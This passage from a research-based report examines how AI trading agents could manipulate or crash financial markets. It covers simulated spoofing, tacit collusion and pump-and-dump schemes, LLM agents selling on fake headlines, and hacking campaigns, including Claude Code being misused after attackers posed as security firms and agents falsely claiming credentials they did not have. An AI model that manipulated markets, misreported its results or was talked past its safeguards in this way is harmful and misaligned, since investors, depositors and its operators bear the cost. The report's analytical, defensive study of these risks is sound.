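The trader profits by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones, because four separate purchases raise the price by 4θ while two double-sized sales lower it by only 2.83θ. A trader can also sell short in small pieces and buy back in large ones. This earns the same 1.17θ and leaves the price lower than it was, which would suit someone who wants to do damage.

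Profit also depends on trade size. The extra cost grows with the square of the trade size, but the gain from impact grows more slowly, so large trades can lose money when smaller ones make a profit. If κ were three times θ instead of half of it, this round trip would lose about 29θ. If every trade were also a fiftieth as large, it would make about 0.006θ.

Studies of real markets have often found that the impact of single trades grows less than proportionally with size. Profiting from this is still not easy, mainly because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the manipulator. In the version of the model that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on the volatility of Microsoft's shares, the random movement in each step is 168θ. With that much noise, the result of the example would typically differ from the expected profit of 1.17θ by about 980θ in either direction. The trader would need to repeat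 the trades some 700,000 times before the average profit was as large as the typical error in measuring it.

Another obstacle is that the trader doesn't know θ, δ or κ and has to estimate them from past trades. In the model the impact lasts forever, but in real markets part of it usually fades, so the price may fall back before the selling begins. Brokers and exchanges also charge fees.

### An agent that learned the round trip

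Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could find a profitable round trip without knowing how the market worked. They made price impact strongly curved by setting δ to 0.1, so a trade of 10 units moved the price only 1.26 times as far as a trade of 1 unit. The agent had 21 steps to buy and sell. It could observe only its holdings, the step number and the price, and it trained on 500 simulated round trips.

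They compared it with a more conventional method, which estimates θ, δ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculates the best plan. This method had an advantage because it assumed the correct form of the model and only had to estimate the parameters. They also calculated a plan with full knowledge of the market, and tested all the approaches on 1,000 new simulations. The average profits below are in multiples of θ.

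| Method | Low volatility | Intermediate volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 round trips | 5 | 5 | 11 (could be luck) |
| Estimated model, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated model, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Full knowledge of the market | 23 | 25 (could be luck) | 48 (could be luck) |

At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit, not even the plan with full knowledge. At intermediate volatility, the agent made a small profit that was unlikely to be luck. The plan with full knowledge earned five times as much on average, but its results varied so widely that the profit could have been luck. At low volatility, the estimated model earned more than twice as much as the agent when it had ten times as much data, but it lost heavily when it had the same amount.

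The researchers took the high level of volatility from Microsoft's shares, and the intermediate level is less than a fifth of that. So the agent succeeded only in markets much calmer than the one that most resembled a real share.

The agent also had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. The researchers' reward formula rewarded it for the value of what it bought, which encouraged it to buy at every step, and the rules then made it sell everything at the end. When they reversed the sign in the formula, the agent sold first and had to buy back. It mostly had to learn how fast to trade. According to the researchers' equations, a trader who buys equal amounts for 20 steps and then sells everything at once can expect to earn at most about 5θ, which is what the agent earned.

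### Spoofing a simulated exchange

An agent can't spoof a market that consists of one price formula, because there are no waiting orders and nobody to mislead. *Learning Not to Spoof* instead used the simulator from *ABIDES* (2019), in which many programmed traders send orders to an artificial exchange. Together, these traders can closely reproduce the record of a past trading day, and a large order keeps affecting the price long after it arrives.

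*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) first tested a hand-written spoofing strategy, which worked. An agent with a restricted set of actions also made money, without spoofing. The researcher then gave a learning agent the full range of actions, with profit as its only aim and nothing to steer it towards spoofing. It earned more than the hand-written spoofing strategies for most of the order sizes tested. A spoofing detector scored its actions in sequences of twenty, and the average score was 0.755. The researcher concluded that the agent had "inadvertently learned" to spoof.

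This is better evidence of unprompted manipulation than the round-trip experiment, because the agent could have traded honestly at a profit and found that spoofing was more profitable. However, the actions available to it already included the orders that a spoofer needs, and the market contained traders who predicted the price from the balance of waiting orders. If real traders have learned to distrust large orders that appear and then disappear, the same tactic would earn less.

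### A manipulator with a bet elsewhere

Some manipulators don't need their trades to make money. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman simulated a trader who held contracts tied to a benchmark, a published figure that determines what other contracts pay. The simulated benchmark depended on the prices of recent trades. Some versions of the manipulator followed simple rules, and others used reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but more than made up for it on the contracts, at the expense of whoever held the other side.

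In the round-trip example, if impact is linear and κ equals θ, the trader loses 6θ, but the price has risen by 4θ just before the first sale. If the trader also holds a contract that pays ten times that rise, the contract pays 40θ and the whole scheme earns 34θ. A market in which no round trip can make a profit on its own is therefore safe only from manipulators who have nothing at stake elsewhere. A short seller with a large position already has such a stake, and so might a hostile government that wants the price to fall.

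### Collusion that nobody arranged

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 shares, the price rises by $8 and each earns $4 a share, or $16. If each buys only 3, the price rises by $6 and each earns $6 a share, or $18. But this restraint is hard to keep up, because if one buys 4.5 while the other buys 3, the first earns $20.25 and the second only $13.50. Without an agreement, each would normally end up buying 4.

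In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two learning agents in a simulated market much like this one. Both knew the value of the asset, but they couldn't communicate or see each other's orders. The market also contained "noise traders", who bought and sold at random; investors who traded on their own fixed idea of the asset's value; and a market maker, who set the price.

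Each agent kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from each of 15 possible order sizes. The table had a separate row for every combination of the last price, the last value and the current value, for a total of 46,500 entries. The agents began by choosing orders at random and gradually came to rely on those with the best record. This form of reinforcement learning is called Q-learning. These agents are far simpler than the ones that run on language models.

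The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and scored the results on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, the agents averaged about 0.75 and earned roughly 10% more than they would have by competing. Even a perfect cartel would earn only slightly more. In the example above, moving from $16 to $18 is an increase of 12.5%.

To find out what held this arrangement together, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade too aggressively for a single period. That agent gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and lost money, and then they gradually returned to restraint. A large enough random shock to the price had the same effect, since the agents could see only the price and not who had moved it. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that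 the agents traded with restraint because a price outside its usual range triggered aggressive trading that lost them both money.

When there was a lot of random trading, the agents also earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. If one was forced to overtrade, the other didn't react. Their restraint came from a flaw in how they learned. Sometimes a large order coincided with a wave of random buying, and the agent lost heavily. It then gave large orders a low score and stopped placing them, so it never got the results that would have corrected the score. Scores raised by good luck were corrected, because the agent kept repeating the order until its average result came down. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the agents end up avoiding aggressive trading in both cases and benefit from it in the long run.

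These profits came at the expense of other investors, mainly those with fixed ideas about value when random trading was light, and noise traders when it was heavy. Prices also carried less information and the market became less liquid. This is closer to a hidden tax than to an attack, though the lower liquidity could make a later fire sale worse.

### Building a bubble together

Collusion of this kind keeps trading quiet. A later study by the same three economists produced the opposite, which is closer to the scenario of a destabilised market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) forum, describes the study's main results. The agents in the study could plan, meaning they considered how an order today would change the situation tomorrow. The market also contained trend-followers, who buy because a price has been rising.

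When good news raised the value of the asset, the agents bought more than the news justified. The price rose above the asset's true value, and trend-followers bought as well. The agents then sold to them, and the price fell back to the true value. Agents can also do the reverse, exaggerating a fall and then buying back cheaply. This amounts to a pump and dump without false claims, and in Goldstein's account it required neither communication nor an explicit intention to manipulate.

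Cooperation of this sort should be harder than simple restraint. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons. Once a large bubble has formed, each agent has a motive to sell before the others do. And if one agent fails to join in and no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. The agents still kept cooperating by using a more elaborate version of the earlier price-based rule, which they settled on when trend-following was strong.

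Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta that gives some earlier support for the importance of trend-followers. In it, a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated variation and selection, arrived at a pump and dump in an artificial market with trend-following traders. In both cases the manipulator needed other traders to react predictably.

Goldstein illustrates the planning result with a single price path, which shows the shape of the manipulation but gives little idea of how large it would be in a real market. Whether such a bubble would hurt an economy would also depend on how much the trend-followers had borrowed, since heavy borrowing could turn the bubble's collapse into a fire sale.

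### What a malicious operator could take from this

All these agents aimed to make money, and none was told to disrupt anything. In most of the experiments, the researchers watched for manipulation but did not ask for it. So the results are mainly evidence about accidental misbehaviour, of a kind that could happen at a respectable fund.

An operator who wanted to cause harm could apply the same methods by training many agents and keeping those that moved the price most, or by rewarding an agent for lowering the price instead of for making a profit. The experiments did not test this, because their agents were told only to earn money. But if an agent learns to spoof without being asked, it seems reasonable to infer that rewarding the effects of spoofing should make it more likely to do so.

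The collusion results may add less to the danger of deliberate misuse than they seem to. The surprise was that separate agents cooperated without an agreement, but a single operator who controls several accounts can coordinate them directly, as human manipulators have long done. Unplanned cooperation matters more to regulators, because, as Goldstein points out, they have traditionally looked for communication or intent when investigating collusion, and here they might find neither. A malicious operator could perhaps exploit this by claiming to have asked only for profit, whether or not the law would accept that claim.

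Agents that learn would help a malicious operator most by finding tactics that people haven't thought of. The experiments so far give little evidence that they can. The agents found spoofing, cartels and the pump and dump, all of which human traders already knew.

### How far real markets differ

These experiments use toy markets, and Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. If each period lasted one second of the American trading day, this would take between about three and a half and 8,500 years, and no real market stays the same for that long. In the basic experiments, both agents used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers consider helpful for collusion but not strictly necessary.

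A firm would train its agents in a simulation first, as the researchers did. Each experiment took up to six hours on 400 processor cores, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. But how well the agents then perform depends on how closely the simulation matches the real market. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world better than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but the simulation may not reproduce a real market, where thousands of traders change their behaviour, including in response to the agent.

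Capital is a more practical limit. To move a price by trading, a manipulator has to account for a large share of the trading and hold the position while it could still lose money. This may take thousands of dollars for the shares of a very small company, but could take billions for a government bond market. The markets a small group could afford to manipulate are therefore mostly ones whose collapse would hurt few people. Spoofing is cheaper because the spoofer doesn't intend the large orders to be filled, but the spoofer must still put up collateral and risks someone filling them.

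Surveillance works better against spoofing than against tacit collusion. An exchange records every order and cancellation, and spoofing leaves a recognisable pattern in those records, as the detector in *Learning Not to Spoof* suggests. Detection is still difficult because honest market makers cancel most of their orders too. Enforcement can also be slow. Sarao was charged almost five years after the Flash Crash. Tacit collusion would be harder still to prove. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the machines come to behave in a way that is "difficult to detect", and there are no public data on which traders use which algorithms.

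Rival traders might stop a manipulator sooner than a regulator would. If they notice that someone always buys in small pieces and then sells everything, they can sell just before the manipulator does and take the profit themselves. Human traders may also still have an advantage over AI in many cases, according to early theoretical work described in slides on the ECB's website that accompany Goldstein's paper. Goldstein's explanation is that people can have information the algorithms lack.

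Dou and colleagues tested whether better algorithms would end the collusion. They let the agents choose how sophisticated their learning methods would be, and the agents tended to settle on cruder ones, even though either could have gained by improving alone. That result applies to agents that learned side by side, whereas a new firm with a better algorithm has no reason to switch to a cruder one.

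Rivals need money to do any of this, and in the planning study the arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a bubble, had limited funds. Real arbitrageurs are often short of funds in a panic too, so a price may be easier to push. But panics also make prices very volatile, and in the round-trip experiment even full knowledge of the market did not produce a reliable profit at high volatility. A manipulator who needs each trade to be profitable might therefore do better to avoid a panic, while one who only wants the price to fall, or has already bet on a fall elsewhere, would have good reason to wait for one.

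## False news aimed at investors, depositors and trading agents

A false report can move a price much more cheaply than trading can, because it changes what other people think an asset is worth, and they then trade with their own money.

### The Emulex hoax

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, used a false press release to briefly cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion. His own position in the company was worth about $240,000. According to the complaint that the SEC (2000) filed six days later, he had sold short 3,000 shares at an average price of $80 and had a paper loss of more than $97,000 after the price rose above $113. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributed companies' press releases. On the evening of 24 August he emailed it a false one in Emulex's name, which claimed that the company's chief executive had resigned,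 that it would restate a profit as a loss and that the SEC was investigating its accounting.

Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning. According to the SEC, the collapse began at 10:13, when a news service ran a headline based on the release. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading after Emulex told it the release was false. The shares resumed trading later that day and closed at $105.75. Just before the halt, Jakob bought shares to replace the ones he had borrowed, then bought 3,500 more, which he sold three days later. He made over $241,000 in all. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

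In those 16 minutes traders exchanged more than 750 times as many shares as Jakob had sold short, so his trades can hardly have affected the price. Some shareholders sold because they believed the report. "People jumped from the 20th floor, but there wasn't a fire," the finance professor Meir Statman told the Los Angeles Times (2000). Potential buyers also had a reason to hold back, since they couldn't tell whether the sellers knew something they didn't.

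The $2.2 billion figure overstates what people lost, because it multiplies the fall in price by all of Emulex's roughly 36 million shares, and only about 6% of them were traded. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million. That is still about 450 times Jakob's profit, so a similar attack might appeal to someone who cared more about causing harm than making money. But the losses fell on people who traded one company's shares, and the price recovered the same day.

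### Later hoaxes and a mistaken headline

Three later false reports moved the whole American market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the loss at $136 billion within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, so the attack was malicious but apparently political. The paper cites it as a case in which the attacker profited from an earlier trade, though no such trade is publicly known.

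On 22 May 2023 several social media accounts, some with paid verification marks, shared a fake picture, apparently made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 dipped by roughly 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion. It isn't clear who made the picture or whether they wanted to move the market.

The largest swing seems to have come from a mistake. On 7 April 2025, as shares fell sharply because of new American tariffs, posts on X claimed that a White House adviser had said the president was considering a 90-day pause. The posts appear to have come from a misreading of a television interview. News organisations repeated the claim, and the S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, was soon up more than 3%. The White House then called the report false, and the gains disappeared. Two days later the president announced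 a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, so the claim had at least been plausible.

| False report | Effect | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | One company's value fell by $2.2 billion | 16 minutes, reversed the same day | Malicious, for profit |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | American shares lost $136 billion | Minutes | Malicious, apparently political |
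| Pentagon picture, 2023 | S&P 500 fell about 0.3% | Minutes | Fabricated, motive unknown |
| Tariff-pause headline, 2025 | S&P 500 swung by several per cent | Well under an hour | Apparently a mistake |

The only one of the four incidents that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The Emulex release and the tweet came from sources that traders trusted, and the tariff headline reached traders desperate for good news. None of the four did lasting harm, because a false claim about a public fact is usually easy to check. An attacker would have more time with a claim that nobody can quickly disprove, such as a rumour that a bank has hidden losses.

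### What agents could add

Language models make false reports cheaper to produce. In a British test that Tech Monitor describes, researchers generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute. An agent could also write different versions of a rumour for pensioners and company treasurers, in the language of every country where a bank has customers. If the agent also controlled a trading account, it could sell short, post the rumour when few buyers were around, and buy back before anyone issued a denial.

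However, getting false news out through a trusted source has always been harder than writing it. Jakob's hoax needed only one email, but it had to go to a company whose releases journalists and investors trusted. A thousand posts from unknown accounts might make a claim look widely confirmed, but they don't replace that trust. An agent would probably be more dangerous if it could hack into a trusted account.

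Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a trading agent would learn to coordinate its posts with its trades. In a simulated exchange, he replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one index fund. About every 30 seconds, a reinforcement learning agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a sentiment score between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive). A small language model then wrote a social media post with that sentiment, based on the latest orders.

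The intended victim was a simpler trader that read a sample of posts about once a minute, judged whether the mood was good or bad, and bought or sold accordingly. Byrd told the learning agent only to maximise its reward, the percentage change in its portfolio's value. The agent had no information about what its second number did.

The agent's average daily profit was 50% higher when its posts reached the other trader than when it could only trade, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to influence the other trader through the mood of its posts. If so, this is a pump and dump with real messages, which the agents in the earlier trading experiments could not send.

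The 50% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agent's profit rose by about $270 a day, but the other trader's losses rose by only about $2.50 a day, or 14%, so nearly all of the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react. Results for a single security typically varied by $1,500 to $2,500 from run to run, and Byrd reports no test of whether luck could explain the difference. He measured the profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. The other trader followed a fixed rule and never learned to ignore the posts, and Byrd suggests letting it learn in future work.

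### How three language models reacted to fake news

Byrd's victim could only count positive and negative posts. A trading agent that runs on a large language model can consider whether a report is plausible, so it might be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena tested this in their FARSIGHT study.

Researchers rated 15 published designs for trading agents on nine measures of how well they would withstand market shocks and attacks. Fourteen of the designs read news. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none described a design that both recorded where a report came from and required a second source. Seven of the designs had public code, but none of that code included a loss limit or a cap on holdings that was enforced outside the model.

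These ratings cover research prototypes, and a poor rating means only that a paper didn't describe a safeguard. None of the seven code releases could place a real order. When Wang and Saxena had a language model repeat the assessment, 53% of its judgements differed from those of the human experts, so the finer distinctions may depend on the rater.

Next they gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and a description of the last few minutes of trading. In half the cases they added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Models that sold got rid of all or nearly all their shares.

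They also responded to old hoaxes. Wang and Saxena attributed each hoax to the type of source that had originally carried it, and in the Emulex release they replaced the company's name with another.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, with "the President" for Obama's name | About 2% or less | 99% | 96% |
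| Pentagon explosion | About 2% or less | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna almost always held its shares after the tweet and the Pentagon report, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. A model can therefore be appropriately cautious, but Luna wasn't when it saw a press release that looked official. Gemini's response to the tweet depended on whether it mentioned Obama. When it did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of the replies in which it didn't sell named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had probably recognised a famous event from its training data rather than judged the claim, which wouldn't help against a new hoax.

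Fooling a trading agent with a false report is similar to hijacking it, but the report contains no hidden instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would probably let it through.

### One headline and 400 agents

A few hundred shares sold by one agent wouldn't move most prices. To see what many agents would do, Wang and Saxena simulated a market in a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, the time a popular published design took in their tests. The agents bought and sold as often as the real models had in the same circumstances. The market also contained value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the stock was underpriced.

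The researchers tested three shocks, each ten minutes into a simulated hour. The first was the fake headline, which reached 14 of every 15 agents. The other two were large sales by an outsider, with no false news. The table shows the deepest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs. The last column gives the results with an automatic halt and loss limits added outside the model.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents | Any of the three, with halt and limits |
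|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

In every run with 400 agents, the headline caused a flash crash, defined in the study as a fall of at least 5%. It caused one in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. In a typical crash, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought the cheap shares. The agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. An attacker who had sold short beforehand could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

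The speed of selling explains most of this. An outsider who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 too low. This is close to the simulated fall of 2.6%. The 400 agents that sold on the headline had slightly fewer shares, about 112,000, but sold them within four minutes, or 467 a second. The same calculation gives a fall of about $5.80.

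The actual fall was larger, probably because each agent sold its 300 shares in one block, which made the price more volatile. In the simulation, as in the Flash Crash, a volatile market is less liquid. Other tests, with 200 DeepSeek agents, support this explanation. The headline caused no crashes when the researchers stopped volatility from reducing liquidity, and none when each agent split its sale into four.

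The larger outside sale was roughly the size of the 2010 crash and lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%, without any attacker or false report. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, and those sales lowered the price further for the other agents. Luna never traded on price changes alone, so it did not add to the fall. The 17.3% figure therefore applies to DeepSeek, not to language models in general, and it is based on only nine DeepSeek answers in each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

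### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

American exchanges have a circuit breaker for individual shares. In the form that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. They ran the fake headline 300 times under this rule, with either 200 or 400 agents, and trading never paused. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. When the outsider made the larger sale, trading paused about twice in each run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

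The automatic halt in the table freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, without input from the language model. The loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. With the limits alone, 6% of runs still crashed after the headline, since most agents sold before they had lost anything.

The effect of such a limit depends heavily on its design. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because the forced sales set off a fire sale.

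Requiring a second source for the headline also prevented the crash, because the simulation contained no second source. Real outlets copy one another, as they did with the Emulex release, so a false story can appear in several places. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed.

### How far the simulation goes

Wang and Saxena also tested the headline in different versions of the market. It still caused a crash in every run with 400 agents when they doubled the number of value traders, showed it to only half of the agents, or used a mixture of the three models. The same happened when they gave the agents five different personalities, although two of these mostly ignored the news.

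Timing was the exception, since 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs when each had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes. Varied cycles may be more realistic, because different people's agents have no reason to run on the same schedule. But 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs, so differences in timing mainly raise the number of agents needed.

That number is hard to translate to a real market. The simulated share is thinly traded, and selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as liquid, a crash took 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's reported agent accounts. But the figure assumes that all 1,500 agents hold the same share, have $30,000 each in it, and decide as one model does. If the typical holding were $1,000, a crash would take about 45,000 agents.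 At present, a crash of this kind seems more plausible in the shares of a small company popular with agents than in those of a large company.

The simulation also leaves out much that would matter in practice. It has only one share, whose true value never changes, so a crash can't spread to other markets or force leveraged funds to sell. No company issues a denial, although a denial might come too late, since the simulated agents sold within about four to eight minutes and Nasdaq took 16 minutes after the headline to halt trading in Emulex. There are also no professional traders, who might notice the pattern and buy early, or might join the selling. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they tested no commercial product and that getting realistic numbers would require fitting the model to a real share's order book.

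The study gives good evidence that agents built in a common way sell on unconfirmed news, and that a few hundred of them selling together can have an effect that would otherwise take a single outsider millions of dollars. It doesn't establish that a headline would crash a real share today.

### Rumours about banks

In principle, false news could do more lasting harm to a bank than to a share. When false news makes a share too cheap, people who know better can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. Depositors who know their bank is sound have no similar reward for leaving their money there. A bank's denial is also less convincing, because a failing bank would probably deny being in trouble too.

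The most widely reported estimate of the danger comes from a 2025 study by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They showed 500 people in Britain AI-generated rumours and jokes about the safety of banks. Afterwards, 33.6% said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27.2% said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

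The respondents only said what they intended to do, and nobody measured actual withdrawals. The researchers assumed an average balance of £8,267, so moving £1 million for £10 would require about 120 people to empty their accounts. Tech Monitor reports a related projection in which 1,000 adverts lead at least 405 people to move a total of £3.3 million. This assumes that people respond to an advert in a busy social media feed almost as they would to a page a researcher had asked them to read. Most people scroll past adverts, and many who felt alarmed would look for other news before emptying an account. Britain's deposit insurance also covered £85,000 per person at each bank at the time, about ten times the assumed average balance.

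The estimate is therefore likely to be far too high for ordinary savers. It is also of little use for assessing the depositors who matter most in a run. As March 2023 showed, these are often companies with balances well above the insured limit, and a single treasurer can move more money than thousands of savers can. A rumour aimed at a few hundred treasurers would be a more serious threat than a mass campaign. Tailoring by AI might make such a rumour more effective, but the study didn't test this.

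Research on real runs suggests that social media makes an existing weakness worse. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with more prior exposure to Twitter lost more of their share value during the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The effect was stronger at banks with more uninsured deposits and larger bond losses. However, most of the paper's evidence concerns share prices rather than withdrawals, and the posts were largely about a real problem. The British study gives First Republic's collapse as an example of what online manipulation can do, but that bank also had real losses and many uninsured deposits, so it is hard to know how much difference any manipulation made.

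False rumours have occasionally started bank runs by themselves. In June 2014 anonymous messages claimed that Bulgaria's First Investment Bank was in trouble, and customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in one day. The authorities had taken control of another large Bulgarian bank a week earlier, so people were already nervous and the rumour was easy to believe. Emergency funding from the government contained the run, and the bank survived. This is probably the best precedent for an attack on depositors, and it worked without AI.

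The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classed the British findings on AI-written rumours as a hazard rather than an incident, because no bank run had taken place. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the British financial technology company Revolut, told Reuters that such a run was unlikely but possible.

The risk could change if customers let agents move their deposits. An agent that reacted to a rumour as DeepSeek and Gemini reacted to the fake headline would transfer the money before the bank could reply. But an agent could also check that insurance covered the whole balance and leave the money where it was, which many frightened people would not do. Wang and Saxena's agents only traded shares, so it is not known which response is more likely.

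## The capabilities a campaign against the financial system would need

Some of the more worrying scenarios combine several kinds of attack, because a rumour that a bank is in trouble is easier to believe if customers can't log in to their accounts. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described a campaign in which attackers hit regional banks with ransomware while selling the banks' shares short. Groups of AI agents coordinate the ransom payments, launder the money through cryptocurrency exchanges and trade on the panic. It also suggested that agents could spread disinformation to start local bank runs.

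This campaign is hypothetical, but the same essay claims that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected real unusual algorithmic trading, which suggested that someone had tampered with the data their models relied on. The essay names no institution, gives no figures for losses and says the details "remain confidential". Outsiders can't check the claim, and unusual trading has many possible causes, so this is weak evidence that such an attack has ever happened.

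### Trading on stolen information and on sabotage

People have combined hacking with trading for years without AI. In the five years to 2015, hackers in Ukraine broke into companies that distribute press releases and passed unpublished earnings announcements to traders, who made more than $100 million, according to the SEC. From 2018 to 2020 the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin and his associates made about $93 million in a similar way. A US court sentenced Klyushin to nine years in prison in 2023.

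These groups traded on true information that everyone would soon have. In the Atlantic Council's scenario, the attackers have to cause the bad news themselves, which few people have tried. In April 2017 a man in Germany bought options that would gain value if shares in the football club Borussia Dortmund fell, then bombed the team's bus. Police arrested him ten days later, partly because the purchases looked suspicious. In 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide publicly offered to tell traders in advance which listed companies it had attacked, so they could short the shares. It isn't publicly known whether anyone accepted.

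The idea is therefore older than AI agents. Agents might change how many people and how much skill and time a campaign needs, and the effect differs a lot from one task to the next.

### Planning over weeks

An attacker has to choose the banks, put the steps in order and change the plan when a step fails. The usual measure of whether an AI agent could do this is the time horizon estimated by METR, a non-profit that tests such agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's figures show this horizon doubling roughly every four months.

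In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A campaign that would take one skilled person four working weeks would be a 160-hour task. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months.

Even then, a model with a 160-hour horizon would fail at half of such tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with a clear measure of success, and nobody tries to stop the agent. A bank's security staff would, and the attacker couldn't start over after being noticed. So time horizons probably overstate how long an agent could run an attack by itself.

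An attacker doesn't need an agent to plan everything, however. In the known cases, people chose the targets and left most of the technical work to agents.

### Breaking in

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies and financial institutions. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but doesn't say whether any of the victims was a bank.

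Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, agents spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, agents spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to steal.

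The people mattered more than these figures suggest. They picked every target, approved each move from scouting to breaking in, and got the model to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. With the model, a few people could do what had previously taken a team of experienced hackers.

The agents also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the group had to check their results. Such errors waste a spy's time, but an attacker who timed a campaign with short selling might bet millions on an outage that never came, wrongly believing that the agents controlled a bank's systems. Newer models may make fewer of these errors.

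In July 2026 attackers used agents against government bodies in Taiwan. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), citing the Israeli security company Dream, reports that over four days the agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. It also reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies.

According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, Taiwan's digital ministry found that the hackers combined manual work with agents, a less novel method than the one Dream described. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the target and set the objective. The ministry's account seems more reliable on this point because the ministry investigated the victims' systems, while Dream, which sells cybersecurity,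 declined to share its data. In both accounts, agents did a large part of the work.

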